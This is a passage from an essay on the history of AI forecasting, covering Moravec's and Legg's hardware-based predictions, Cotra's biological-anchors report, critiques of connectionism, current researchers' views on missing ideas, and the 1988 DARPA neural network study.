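The comparison is a little generous, because Moravec was thinking of general-purpose instructions, whereas a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need this kind of arithmetic, however. Still, few technological forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead come out this close, and these erred on the cautious side.

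When Virginia Tech's machine passed Moravec's 1988 estimate of the human brain's computing speed, nobody had a program that would make it behave like a human brain. Moravec could answer that AI researchers had no access to such machines. He had predicted in 1998 that no one would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate a single person when millions of real people were available. The mobile robots his own company was developing in 2004 ran on about a billion operations per second, which he equated with the brain of a guppy. But by 2009 a laboratory could buy a desktop computer that performed nearly 10 trillion operations per second. Home computers have since passed his higher estimate from 1998 as well, and human-level AI has still not arrived at the end of 2026.

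So human-level AI may be unlikely before computers match the speed of the brain, but it hasn't arrived as soon as they did. Moravec seems to have allowed for some lag. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines running at 100 trillion instructions per second will begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after he expected such machines in homes.

### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same trends to forecast when roughly human-level AI would arrive. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, and the image-recognition breakthrough was still three years away.

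Legg explained the reasoning in 2023 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that an algorithm able to use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would search for one and probably find it. During the 2020s, he expected, it would become possible to train systems on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and big things would follow. This anticipated language models and went beyond Moravec by considering the quantity of training as well as the speed of the finished machine.

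But that account dates from after the language models had appeared, so the 2009 post is a safer guide to what Legg thought at the time. He wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He looked for them in neuroscience, and guessed that deep belief networks or one of several other techniques would be able to do the work of the brain's cortex within ten years. He expected supercomputers to reach $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020, and they did so in 2022. *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), another blogger's report of Legg's argument, describes the danger he saw in this growth. Research groups with almost human-level programs would gain access to machines a thousand times faster than those used to develop the programs, and superintelligence might appear suddenly.

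Legg's date has held up better than his guesses about technique. Believers in the hardware view would expect this, because they think somebody will find an algorithm that works once there is enough computing power and enough people are looking. It could also be luck. In the comments under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI's long-term effects, asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when others with similar knowledge, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he had asked had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which leaves much more room for a late arrival.

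At the end of 2011 Legg added a shorter-term prediction that we can now check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that plays video games, describes images and controls a robot arm, fits this description fairly closely, but it came out in 2022, more than two years late.

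Legg's main forecast has hardly changed. He told Patel that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and later gave the same odds for "minimal AGI." The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

It is too early to call this forecast a success, because the event has not happened. The forecast is on course if "roughly human level" in 1999 meant what Legg now calls minimal AGI. He expects full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. If the 1999 phrase meant full AGI, he now expects it in the early 2030s, which is within his 2009 range but several years past its centre.

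*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* judges that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have a surprisingly good record compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and hardware trends. But these forecasters are a small group who read one another's work, and the same style of reasoning produced Moravec's 1978 forecast. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three or four independent forecasts would be.

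### Speed and training

A brain estimate like Moravec's gives the computing speed of a finished mind. It leaves out the computation needed to produce one, which for a neural network means finding the weights. Moravec was aware of the difference. In his 1998 paper, he imagined factories where computers a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own would process large training sets, and the results would be copied into every robot. He never estimated the total computation this would take or gave a date for it.

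We can attempt the sum for him. A thirty-year upbringing lasts about $10^9$ seconds. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, that makes

$$10^{14} \times 10^9 = 10^{23}$$

operations. OpenAI spent about that much computation on training its language model GPT-3, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020 but was nowhere near human-level AI. The method that people actually had needed more training than a brain's worth of computation for the length of a human upbringing.

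The same calculation gives a much clearer result for 1986. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed $10^{17}$ seconds, or about three billion years, and even a supercomputer a thousand times faster would have needed three million years. The estimate is too low, as GPT-3 showed, but a connectionist could still have concluded from it that a humanlike network was decades away. The inputs for the calculation were available, too. *Mind Children* appeared two years after the *Nature* paper, and the 1988 DARPA study also compared machines with the brains of insects and people.

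However, an enthusiast of the time could have rejected the premise that learning machines would need something like the brain's resources. Nobody knew that training would have to take so much computation, and a better learning procedure might have needed far less. Many of the hopes of 1986 were also for particular skills, such as recognising speech, and an estimate of the brain's computing power does not show how much those skills need. The shortage was foreseeable to anyone who accepted the premise, but McCarthy, for one, did not.

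### Cotra's report and its revision

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the missing quantity, the total computation needed to train a system. Her report on "biological anchors" used this instead of the speed of the brain to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

No one knew that total, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. One was the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Others started from the human brain and varied how long a system has to act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. She weighted the guesses by plausibility, then projected how fast spending on AI would grow, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes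 the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her 50% date for transformative AI twelve years earlier, to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included the surprising speed of recent progress and the possibility that systems could learn enough from tasks with quick feedback. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the shift reflects a change in what she was forecasting.

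Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the original error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the research group Epoch AI estimated the real gain at about 200%. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 breakthrough had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because, she argued, researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. She also said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old ones that are nearly solved.

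A simplified version of the calculation shows why this mattered so much. Cotra's typical requirement lay about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a factor of a trillion. If the effective amount of computation grows 3.6 times a year, as the model expected, crossing that gap takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years}$$

and at the measured rate of 10.7 times a year it takes about 12. From 2020, those waits end in 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own 50% date was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.) A tenfold mistake about the brain, by contrast, costs one or two years at these rates. The critics who mocked the evolutionary anchors had found the strangest part of the report, but the date depended far more on the growth rates.

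One of Cotra's critics, the blogger Nostalgebraist, did notice that the estimate for algorithms rested on one paper, but mentioned it only in passing while complaining that the model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research later objected that the model treated such growth rates as single known values. With a range for each, it would have given early dates a much higher probability. The report instead gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as soon as many forecasters now expect.

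When an analyst put Epoch's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030. The change identifies the source of the old error, but it can't confirm the new date, because the figures come from the years the model was meant to predict. Cotra has continued to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In January 2026 she predicted how well AI would do at software engineering over the year, and by March she considered the prediction much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

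Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He doubts that a brain's computation has any fixed relation to what an artificial system needs, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. So far progress has continued within deep learning, which favours Cotra's view of how AI would develop, but Yudkowsky's expectation that it would arrive before 2050 looks better than her forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, offered a more modest defence of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms but still thought the method could set rough limits on when AI might arrive.

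Used that way, the method would have helped the connectionists of 1986, because their machines fell short by so many orders of magnitude that any reasonable choice of anchor would have ruled out a date in the 1990s. It gives much less guidance once the gap is small. The quantity Cotra got most wrong, "algorithmic progress", is also not a hardware trend. It expresses the value of new ideas as the amount of computing power they save, which works only for ideas that reduce the computing power needed for an existing ability.

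## The view that ideas were missing in 1986 and may be missing now

The last explanation of the 26-year wait is that deep learning needed ideas that do more than save computing power. Such ideas enable a network to do things it could not otherwise do at any affordable size, and we can't predict from price trends when someone will have them. In 1988 two pairs of critics were already arguing that connectionism had problems that faster machines alone would not solve.

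### Small problems and large ones

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with an epilogue on the revival. They mainly objected that success on small problems does not show that a method will work on large ones. They pointed out that backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate gradients, and that a network using it still learns by gradient descent, with whatever weaknesses gradient descent has. The connectionists had not worked out how the difficulty of learning would grow with the size of the problem.

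The symmetry network from the *Nature* paper illustrates the worry. Its weights doubled from one mirror-image pair of inputs to the next. If the doubling continues, the largest weight for a row of 100 inputs must be about 560 trillion times the smallest. Training also gets longer. Twenty inputs allow more than a million patterns, so the 1,425 sweeps that the small network needed would take about 1.5 billion presentations.

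Using two hidden units for every mirror-image pair avoids this particular obstacle. Each unit then has to compare only two positions, and the weights can stay the same size however long the row is. A network may also learn the rule from a small sample of the patterns. So the elegant solution with only two hidden units gave neither optimists nor pessimists a good guide to how backpropagation would do on larger problems.

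Readers had made a similar mistake about the 1969 edition of *Perceptrons*. They took it as proof that neural networks were a dead end, but its proofs covered only networks without hidden units. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* retells the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI as the story of Snow White, with the book as the pig's heart that was mistaken for the princess's.

The epilogue is still right that a method that works on toy problems may not scale, and many AI methods have worked on nothing else. But this turned out to be a bad reason to expect little of backpropagation. The procedure that trained fewer than 600 connections on family trees now trains language models with hundreds of billions of weights. Minsky and Papert had shown only that nobody knew whether the method would scale.

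### "John loves the girl"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the problem was how networks represent things, so a bigger network of the same kind would not help. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observe that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John." They call this property systematicity. A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can always say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say only the first.

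Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by the parts of the sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a verb that links two noun phrases, one rule of grammar covers both sentences, along with "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl." They argue that thought is systematic in the same way, so thoughts must also have parts that the mind can rearrange. Connectionist networks, they claim, have no such parts. If one unit stands for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person someone loves, the two units are no more alike than either is like a unit for "has a handle." There is then no reason to expect that a network that can represent one thought can also represent the other.

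The family-tree network used one input unit for Colin when he was the first person in a fact and a separate output unit when he was the answer. This was a weakness because the network had to learn separately that Colin has a certain aunt and that she has a nephew called Colin.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a system of symbols, as transistors implement a program. But the symbols would then explain thought, and connectionism would only describe the hardware.

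Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that an engineer can give a conventional computer more memory without changing its program, but can't do the same for a network, because adding units changes its connections, which are its program. They thought people resemble the conventional computer in this respect, since people can in principle understand sentences of any length and do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that people have this open-ended ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat," and that sentence can continue with more clauses of the same kind.

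Today's language models do what, according to these arguments, networks could do only by implementing symbols. They distinguish who loves whom, and they write long formal proofs in which swapping the two sides of a relation would usually make the proof fail. They can do this partly because of their design. A language model starts from the same list of numbers for "John" wherever the name appears, represents its position separately, and uses attention to relate it to the other words. The same weights also work on short and long texts, so a model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as a person uses paper.

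A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that such a network has learned to implement symbols. That may be right as a theory of thought, but it matters less to a forecaster, who wants to know whether networks can acquire the ability at all.

Still, the two critics had found a real weakness in the networks of their day, and fixing it took new designs as well as larger networks. This supports the view that technique was missing more than it supports the scaling argument. But the critics could not have predicted when the fix would come, because they didn't expect the form it took.

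### What four researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun published an early version of backpropagation in 1985 and later built digit-reading networks at Bell Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but have no reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He thinks they lack a "world model," which predicts how the world will change in response to an action, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company that is trying to build one. A machine with such a model could compare several plans and pick one that reaches its goal.

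LeCun's evidence is that AI proves theorems, while robots struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the same event, adds his example that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet no company has built a car that drives itself anywhere a person could.

AMI Labs' design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable detail. It is still a neural network that learns by backpropagation, so LeCun wants to build on the method of 1986. He gave no year for success. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, without a superhuman machine suddenly appearing.

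Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also worked on learning in the 1980s. He and his colleagues built networks of neuron-like units that learned by trial and error. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, have no real goal in the world, and do not learn from the consequences of their actions once they are in use. He thinks the missing element is continual learning from experience, in which a machine acts, observes the results and corrects itself for as long as it is in use. He argued for this as a research direction and gave no date for it.

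Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who built the 2012 image-recognition network with Hinton, now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the laboratory, summarises an interview he gave Patel in November 2025. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought more data, weights and computing power would still bring progress, but probably no leap like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research. He considered the central defect to be that models generalise far worse than people do. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

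The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols, particularly symbolic models of the world, alongside neural networks. He also complains that current systems make things up. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus seriously doubts Musk's forecast that AI will do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, have a bet about ten difficult tasks with the same deadline. In September 2026 Marcus counted roughly none of them as solved. He expects AI to fall short by the deadline but doesn't say when he expects it to succeed.

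Sutton, Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Sutton and Sutskever may be describing overlapping problems, since a machine that kept learning in use would need fewer examples in advance. LeCun's and Marcus's proposals also overlap, although Marcus favors symbols and LeCun does not. Human-level AI can't arrive until the last of several ideas is found if all four are right. But if their diagnoses are rivals, most of them are wrong, and the agreement of four famous researchers that something is missing is weaker evidence than it seems.

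### An idea has no price trend

On this view, backpropagation was necessary but not sufficient for what came later. Nobody could predict when the remaining ideas would be found, because estimating how long it takes to find something requires some notion of what it is. A forecaster in 1986 could extrapolate the price of computing, but there was no similar trend for attention or for the fixes that kept the error signal usable across many layers. If getting from current models to human-level AI also requires unknown ideas, today's forecasters can't predict when those will be found either.

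An outsider may not know whether an idea is still missing. In August 2026, 机器之心 repeated an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. If the rumour was true, the laboratory had already begun, in private, to close one of the gaps on Sutton's list.

In 2017 MIT Technology Review suggested looking for the next big thing among clever people pursuing "ideas that don't really work yet," like backpropagation in the 1980s. That description fits AMI Labs, but it also fits most research that never works.

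The same article also gives reason for caution about the inference. It raised the possibility that the field had got nearly all it could out of backpropagation, in which case progress might level off. It quoted Eyal Dechter, a cognitive scientist then defending his thesis at MIT, who thought computers were nowhere near replacing lawyers because lawyers read and talk to people. "We're so far," he said. Five years later the public was talking to chatbots that had learned by backpropagation. Replacing lawyers takes more than conversation, but reading and talking were the abilities Dechter had singled out. He was right that the systems of 2017 lacked something, but supplying it took much less time than his remark implied.

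A forecaster can take the possibility of a missing idea into account without knowing what the idea is. Let $q$ be the probability that human-level AI needs one, $P_0$ the chance of human-level AI by a given year if it doesn't, and $P_1$ the chance if it does. The overall chance is

$$P = (1-q)\,P_0 + q\,P_1$$

Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if present methods are enough, and a 10% chance if they are not. If $q$, the probability that present methods are not enough, is 50%, the overall chance is 30%. The 1980s are a reason not to set $q$ at zero, but one episode can't show whether it should be 20% or 80%. Much of the argument between LeCun's side and its opponents is about the value of $q$.

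### The results of autumn 2026

Opponents reply that models keep doing things that were supposed to require new ideas. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is roughly that prime numbers thin out at a known rate and are otherwise spread as evenly as if placed by chance. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof as 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The evening before the announcement, someone at dinner had asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether an AI proof was still several years off.

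VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of problems in algebraic complexity. A 16-year-old student running her own AI pipeline on a laptop contributed solutions to several conjectures in combinatorics.

A result from early September bears more directly on world models. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with different software connecting it to the test, and outdid people on 96% of the levels. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, found that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each environment, such as the lengths of the moving parts and the effect of each control. Using notes like these to predict what an action will do is a good part of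 what LeCun and Marcus ask for, though in a simulated world much simpler than a kitchen.

LeCun answers that mathematics and programming are special because both consist of fairly predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than language. He thinks that outside these two fields, current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.

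In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but denies that it brings human-level AI much closer. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the models for months, and Marcus doubts that they could have done it alone. The models also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a triumph of special-purpose computing that did not carry over to much else.

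The chess comparison is the weakest part of this. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the general models behind the proof also write software and answer legal questions. Lean and mathlib are specialised, but they are tools the models use.

The point about checking is much stronger. A computer can mark a proof right or wrong within minutes, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable score. Nobody can score a business strategy or a cancer treatment so quickly. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on such checks would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. The argument resembles Minsky and Papert's warning about small problems. Success where answers are easy to check does not show that a method will succeed where they are hard to check. Like their warning, this is a reason for doubt but does not show that the method will fail.

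Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra's notes extraordinarily vindicating and says that the key question now is how robust the ability is. If he is right about the notes, something he had long described as missing has arrived. OpenAI has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether this took a new technique or more training of the familiar kind. If more training was enough, the field already had the ideas it needed for this ability, and only a missing idea would make the date impossible to predict. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, makes a similar complaint about the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. He says that they could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all, and that OpenAI's report gives almost no way to tell.

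How much the autumn's results should change a forecast depends on how surprising they would be if an idea were still missing. Someone who thinks the results were twice as likely if present methods suffice as if an idea is missing should lower $q$ from 50% to 33%. In the earlier example, that raises the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 from 30% to 37%. LeCun and Marcus would say that the results were about equally likely either way, since present methods ought to do well at mathematics, and would leave the forecast at 30%. LeCun would find it harder to reconcile his view with a robot that could do the chores in a house it had never seen.

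The results also affect how long a missing idea would take to find. In 1986 every new idea had to come from a person. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda for AI's mathematical work and supply the initial strategies, but Aaronson writes that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to begin improving itself within 12 to 18 months. Researchers can test a new learning procedure by running it, so part of the search for missing ideas is the kind of checkable work AI already does well. The tests are slower and less conclusive than checking a proof, and a procedure that wins on a benchmark may still fail elsewhere. But if AI's help with the search raised $P_1$ from 10% to 30%, the 37% in the example would become 43%, with the chance that something essential is undiscovered still at one in three.

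## What was predicted in the late 1980s, and how the predictions fared

All three views start from the fact that the hopes of 1986 took 26 years to come true. But those hopes count as failed forecasts only if somebody attached dates to them. The one careful, dated forecast about neural networks from the late 1980s was about hardware speed, and it came from a study that DARPA commissioned at the height of the boom.

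### The DARPA study

In the summer of 1987, about 2,000 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego, and a DARPA request for position papers on the subject drew almost 300. People disagreed about whether the field was a new era in computing or a repackaging of old ideas. Jasper Lupo, of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, ordered a national study to find out what the field could do. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) presents the results of that work, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. The study's director was Bernard Widrow, the Stanford professor whose plans from the early 1960s Brooks ridiculed in his column that March.

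Five panels covered the state of the field, theory, simulation, applications and new hardware, and a sixth drew up a research programme for DARPA. The panels met almost daily and heard about 250 presentations. Rumelhart and Sejnowski spoke at the opening symposium, and Minsky gave a talk called "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman asked what neural networks were good for, how anybody knew, and how well other techniques did the same job, and the panels kept repeating his questions.

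The panels were advising DARPA on whether to fund their own field. Rumelhart helped to write the proposed programme. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, whose company sold neural-network hardware, sat on the simulation panel, and Nestor, which sold neural-network software, had a seat on the applications panel. The panels' cautious findings therefore deserve more weight than their enthusiastic ones.

There was plenty of caution. In his introduction, Widrow complained that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the work and made it controversial among scientists. He thought the subject invited this, because talk of modelling the brain and building machines out of brain-like parts sounds sensational even when the work is serious. He wrote that the field still had to prove itself by solving important and difficult problems better than other methods could.

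Lupo said he personally believed neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. The panels expected them only to fill a niche alongside databases and expert systems, and thought them highly unlikely to replace either. The panels were right about databases but greatly underestimated how far neural networks would displace expert systems.

### Four applications in use

The applications panel surveyed 77 projects and found four in use. Nestor had a program that had learned to spot bad loan risks by studying the successes and failures of human loan officers. GTE was installing a monitor that would stop a light-bulb production line when something went wrong. Intel had a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words. The fourth, and commercially the most successful, was a device consisting of a single unit that stabilised voice signals on virtually all long-distance telephone systems.

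At least three of the four products did not use backpropagation. The telephone device and GTE's monitor had no hidden units to train, and Nestor's program used a different learning method. So the products of 1988 were poor evidence for backpropagation, the method people were excited about.

Backpropagation did better in demonstrations, though on small problems. Sejnowski's group trained a network to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, as a step towards finding undersea mines. After about 30,000 presentations of 104 echoes, it correctly classified 90% of another 104, which compared well with human operators and conventional programs. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory trained another network on ten vowels spoken by 67 men, women and children, and its error rate equalled that of the best conventional classifier.

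All four products ran on personal computers. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory plotted the applications' computing needs against the machines available, the applications filled only a small corner of the chart. This fits poorly with the panels' conclusion that hardware was limiting the field. The panels argued that researchers had no money for anything better than a personal computer, and that with even modest funding they would soon use up the spare capacity. That may be true, but as of early 1988 the applications had not reached the limits of the available machines.

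### A forecast for 1993 or 1994

The panels rated both machines and animals in interconnects per second. For a human being, they took 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, operating about 100 times a second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 100 = 10^{16}$$

interconnects per second. Their other figures show how far behind the machines were:

| | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 25,000 |
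| VAX minicomputer | 100,000 |
| Typical simulation tools of 1988 | about 10 million ($10^7$) |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 120 million |
| Fly | 1 billion ($10^9$) |
| Human | 10 million billion ($10^{16}$) |

One research group was using a VAX to run a network of 17 million interconnects to fill in the outline of a tank half hidden by trees. At the speed in the table, one pass through that network would take nearly three minutes.

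The forecast with a specific timeframe was that hardware would reach $10^{10}$ interconnects of storage and $10^{12}$ interconnects per second within five or six years, or by 1993 or 1994. In what amounted to a request for funding, the panels concluded that neural networks would face no major hardware bottleneck in that time if somebody pursued a balanced development programme, and warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness," as it had after 1960.

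The forecast required going from $10^7$ to $10^{12}$ in five and a half years, which is almost 17 doublings, or one every four months. By Moravec's reckoning, ordinary computers in the 1980s doubled in capacity only about every 18 months. The panels were counting on new kinds of hardware, including gallium arsenide chips, analog chips that stored weights as electrical resistances, and holograms that stored them in three dimensions. Their timeline reached $10^{12}$ only with optical devices, which they described as the least mature technology.

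### The money

The proposal that went with the study was for more than $400 million over eight years, as The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported in 1988. *Military Funding*, an essay that draws on an account by Tyler Folsom, puts the figure at $390 million and quotes Lupo's announcement that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI." (By AI he presumably meant expert systems and other programs built on symbols.)

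In November 1988, the Pentagon said that DARPA would spend $33 million over the next 17 months and then decide whether to continue, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That was about $23 million a year, nearly half the roughly $50 million a year recommended in the $400 million proposal.

It also took Feynman's third question seriously. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* describes a two-year trial to compare neural networks with established statistical classifiers for speed, accuracy and cost. The first tasks were sonar, continuous speech and military target recognition.

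*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) recounts that the trial led to a full programme and that the two together lasted eight years. It reports that the evaluations showed neural networks to be clearly superior on all three tasks. Joshua Alspector had sat on the hardware panel in 1988, so this is partly a participant's verdict on his own field, but DARPA did continue the work after the first 17 months.

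### How the hardware forecast turned out

Special-purpose chips did appear on time. In a contribution to the article by Alspector and Dietterich, the engineer Dan Hammerstrom recalls that Intel and his company, Adaptive Solutions, brought neural-network chips to market in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with investment and guidance from DARPA. But the chips were much too small. Intel's analog chip held about 10,000 weights and processed about two billion interconnects per second, one five-hundredth of the forecast rate.

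The panels had expected engineers to link as many as a thousand chips, or more, which would have closed the gap in speed. Five hundred of Intel's chips would together have reached $10^{12}$ interconnects per second, but they would have held only about five million weights, compared with the forecast of ten billion. Intel's speed was also for running a trained network, and training took far longer.

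Ordinary computers did not reach the forecast speed on time either. Processing an interconnect takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the forecast speed equals two trillion operations per second. At the end of 1993, the world's fastest supercomputer reached 124 billion on the standard test, about a sixteenth of the forecast speed. Desktop computers had passed two trillion by 2009, about 15 years after the forecast date.

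The forecast failed on both counts, but networks ended up running on ordinary hardware. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon pointed out at the time that building a chip for just one network could take two or three years. In that time, at 18 months per doubling, an ordinary processor would become about two and a half to four times as fast, and it could run any network. Hammerstrom makes the same point from the designer's side, that there was little reason to invent a new architecture when the next generation of standard chips would double performance anyway. The hardware that eventually trained deep networks came from makers of graphics chips, who had a large market in video games.

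The panels promised this speed only if a balanced programme went ahead, and DARPA started at half the proposed rate. More money would probably have produced better chips, but doubling it seems very unlikely to have produced 2,000 times as many weights.

The warning about the wilderness came partly true, though for a different reason. Computers kept getting faster through the 1990s, but many researchers moved to statistical methods with firmer mathematical foundations.

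### A sum for 1988

A reader of the study could have ignored the exotic technologies and asked when ordinary progress would deliver the speed of a human brain. From $10^7$ to $10^{16}$ is a factor of a billion, and

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{16}}{10^7} \approx 30$$

so it takes about 30 doublings. The date then depends on how long each one takes:

| Doubling time | Speed of a fly ($10^9$) | The panels' target for 1993–94 ($10^{12}$) | Speed of a human brain ($10^{16}$) |
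|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1995 | 2005 | 2018 |
| 18 months | 1998 | 2013 | 2033 |
| 24 months | 2001 | 2021 | 2048 |

Someone making this forecast in 1988 would have had little reason to choose 12 months, the pace of the late 1990s. In the other two rows, brain-like speed is 45 or 60 years away.

We can check the calculation against what has happened since. The $1,999 graphics card of 2025 that reached Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second processes at most $5 \times 10^{13}$ interconnects per second. In 1988 the panels counted machines as affordable up to $100,000. If we ignore inflation and the cost of the computers needed to house the cards, that budget would buy 50 cards with a combined speed of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$. Starting from $10^7$ for the same budget in 1988, speed has doubled about every 16 months. At that pace it would reach the human figure in about 2028, between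 the first two rows of the table.

This forecast is very good for a back-of-the-envelope calculation made 40 years ahead. It required only the study and a rough idea of how fast computers were improving.

### What the sum leaves out

The estimate for the human brain is uncertain. Moravec's estimate from the same year was 10 trillion operations per second, about 2,000 times lower. With an 18-month doubling time, using his figure would have moved the forecast date from 2033 to 2016. A more serious problem is that the forecast, like Moravec's, leaves out the computation needed for training.

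The MIT Lincoln Laboratory panels acknowledged that they knew too little about how training time would grow as researchers applied networks to large, real-world problems. They wrote that training might take as much effort as writing a conventional program. The theory covered only networks with modest numbers of units, while researchers wanted networks with millions.

A year later, Hinton offered a rule. He judged backpropagation "inadequate, in its current form, for larger tasks" because of the way learning time grows. If a network has $N$ weights, one forward and backward pass takes time proportional to $N$. The number of training examples needed to fill its capacity is also proportional to $N$, and so, in experience, is the number of times the weights need correcting. On an ordinary computer, the total is therefore roughly

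$$N \times N \times N = N^3$$

and a network with ten times as many weights takes a thousand times as long to train. Hinton called the rule very approximate and noted that it depended on the task.

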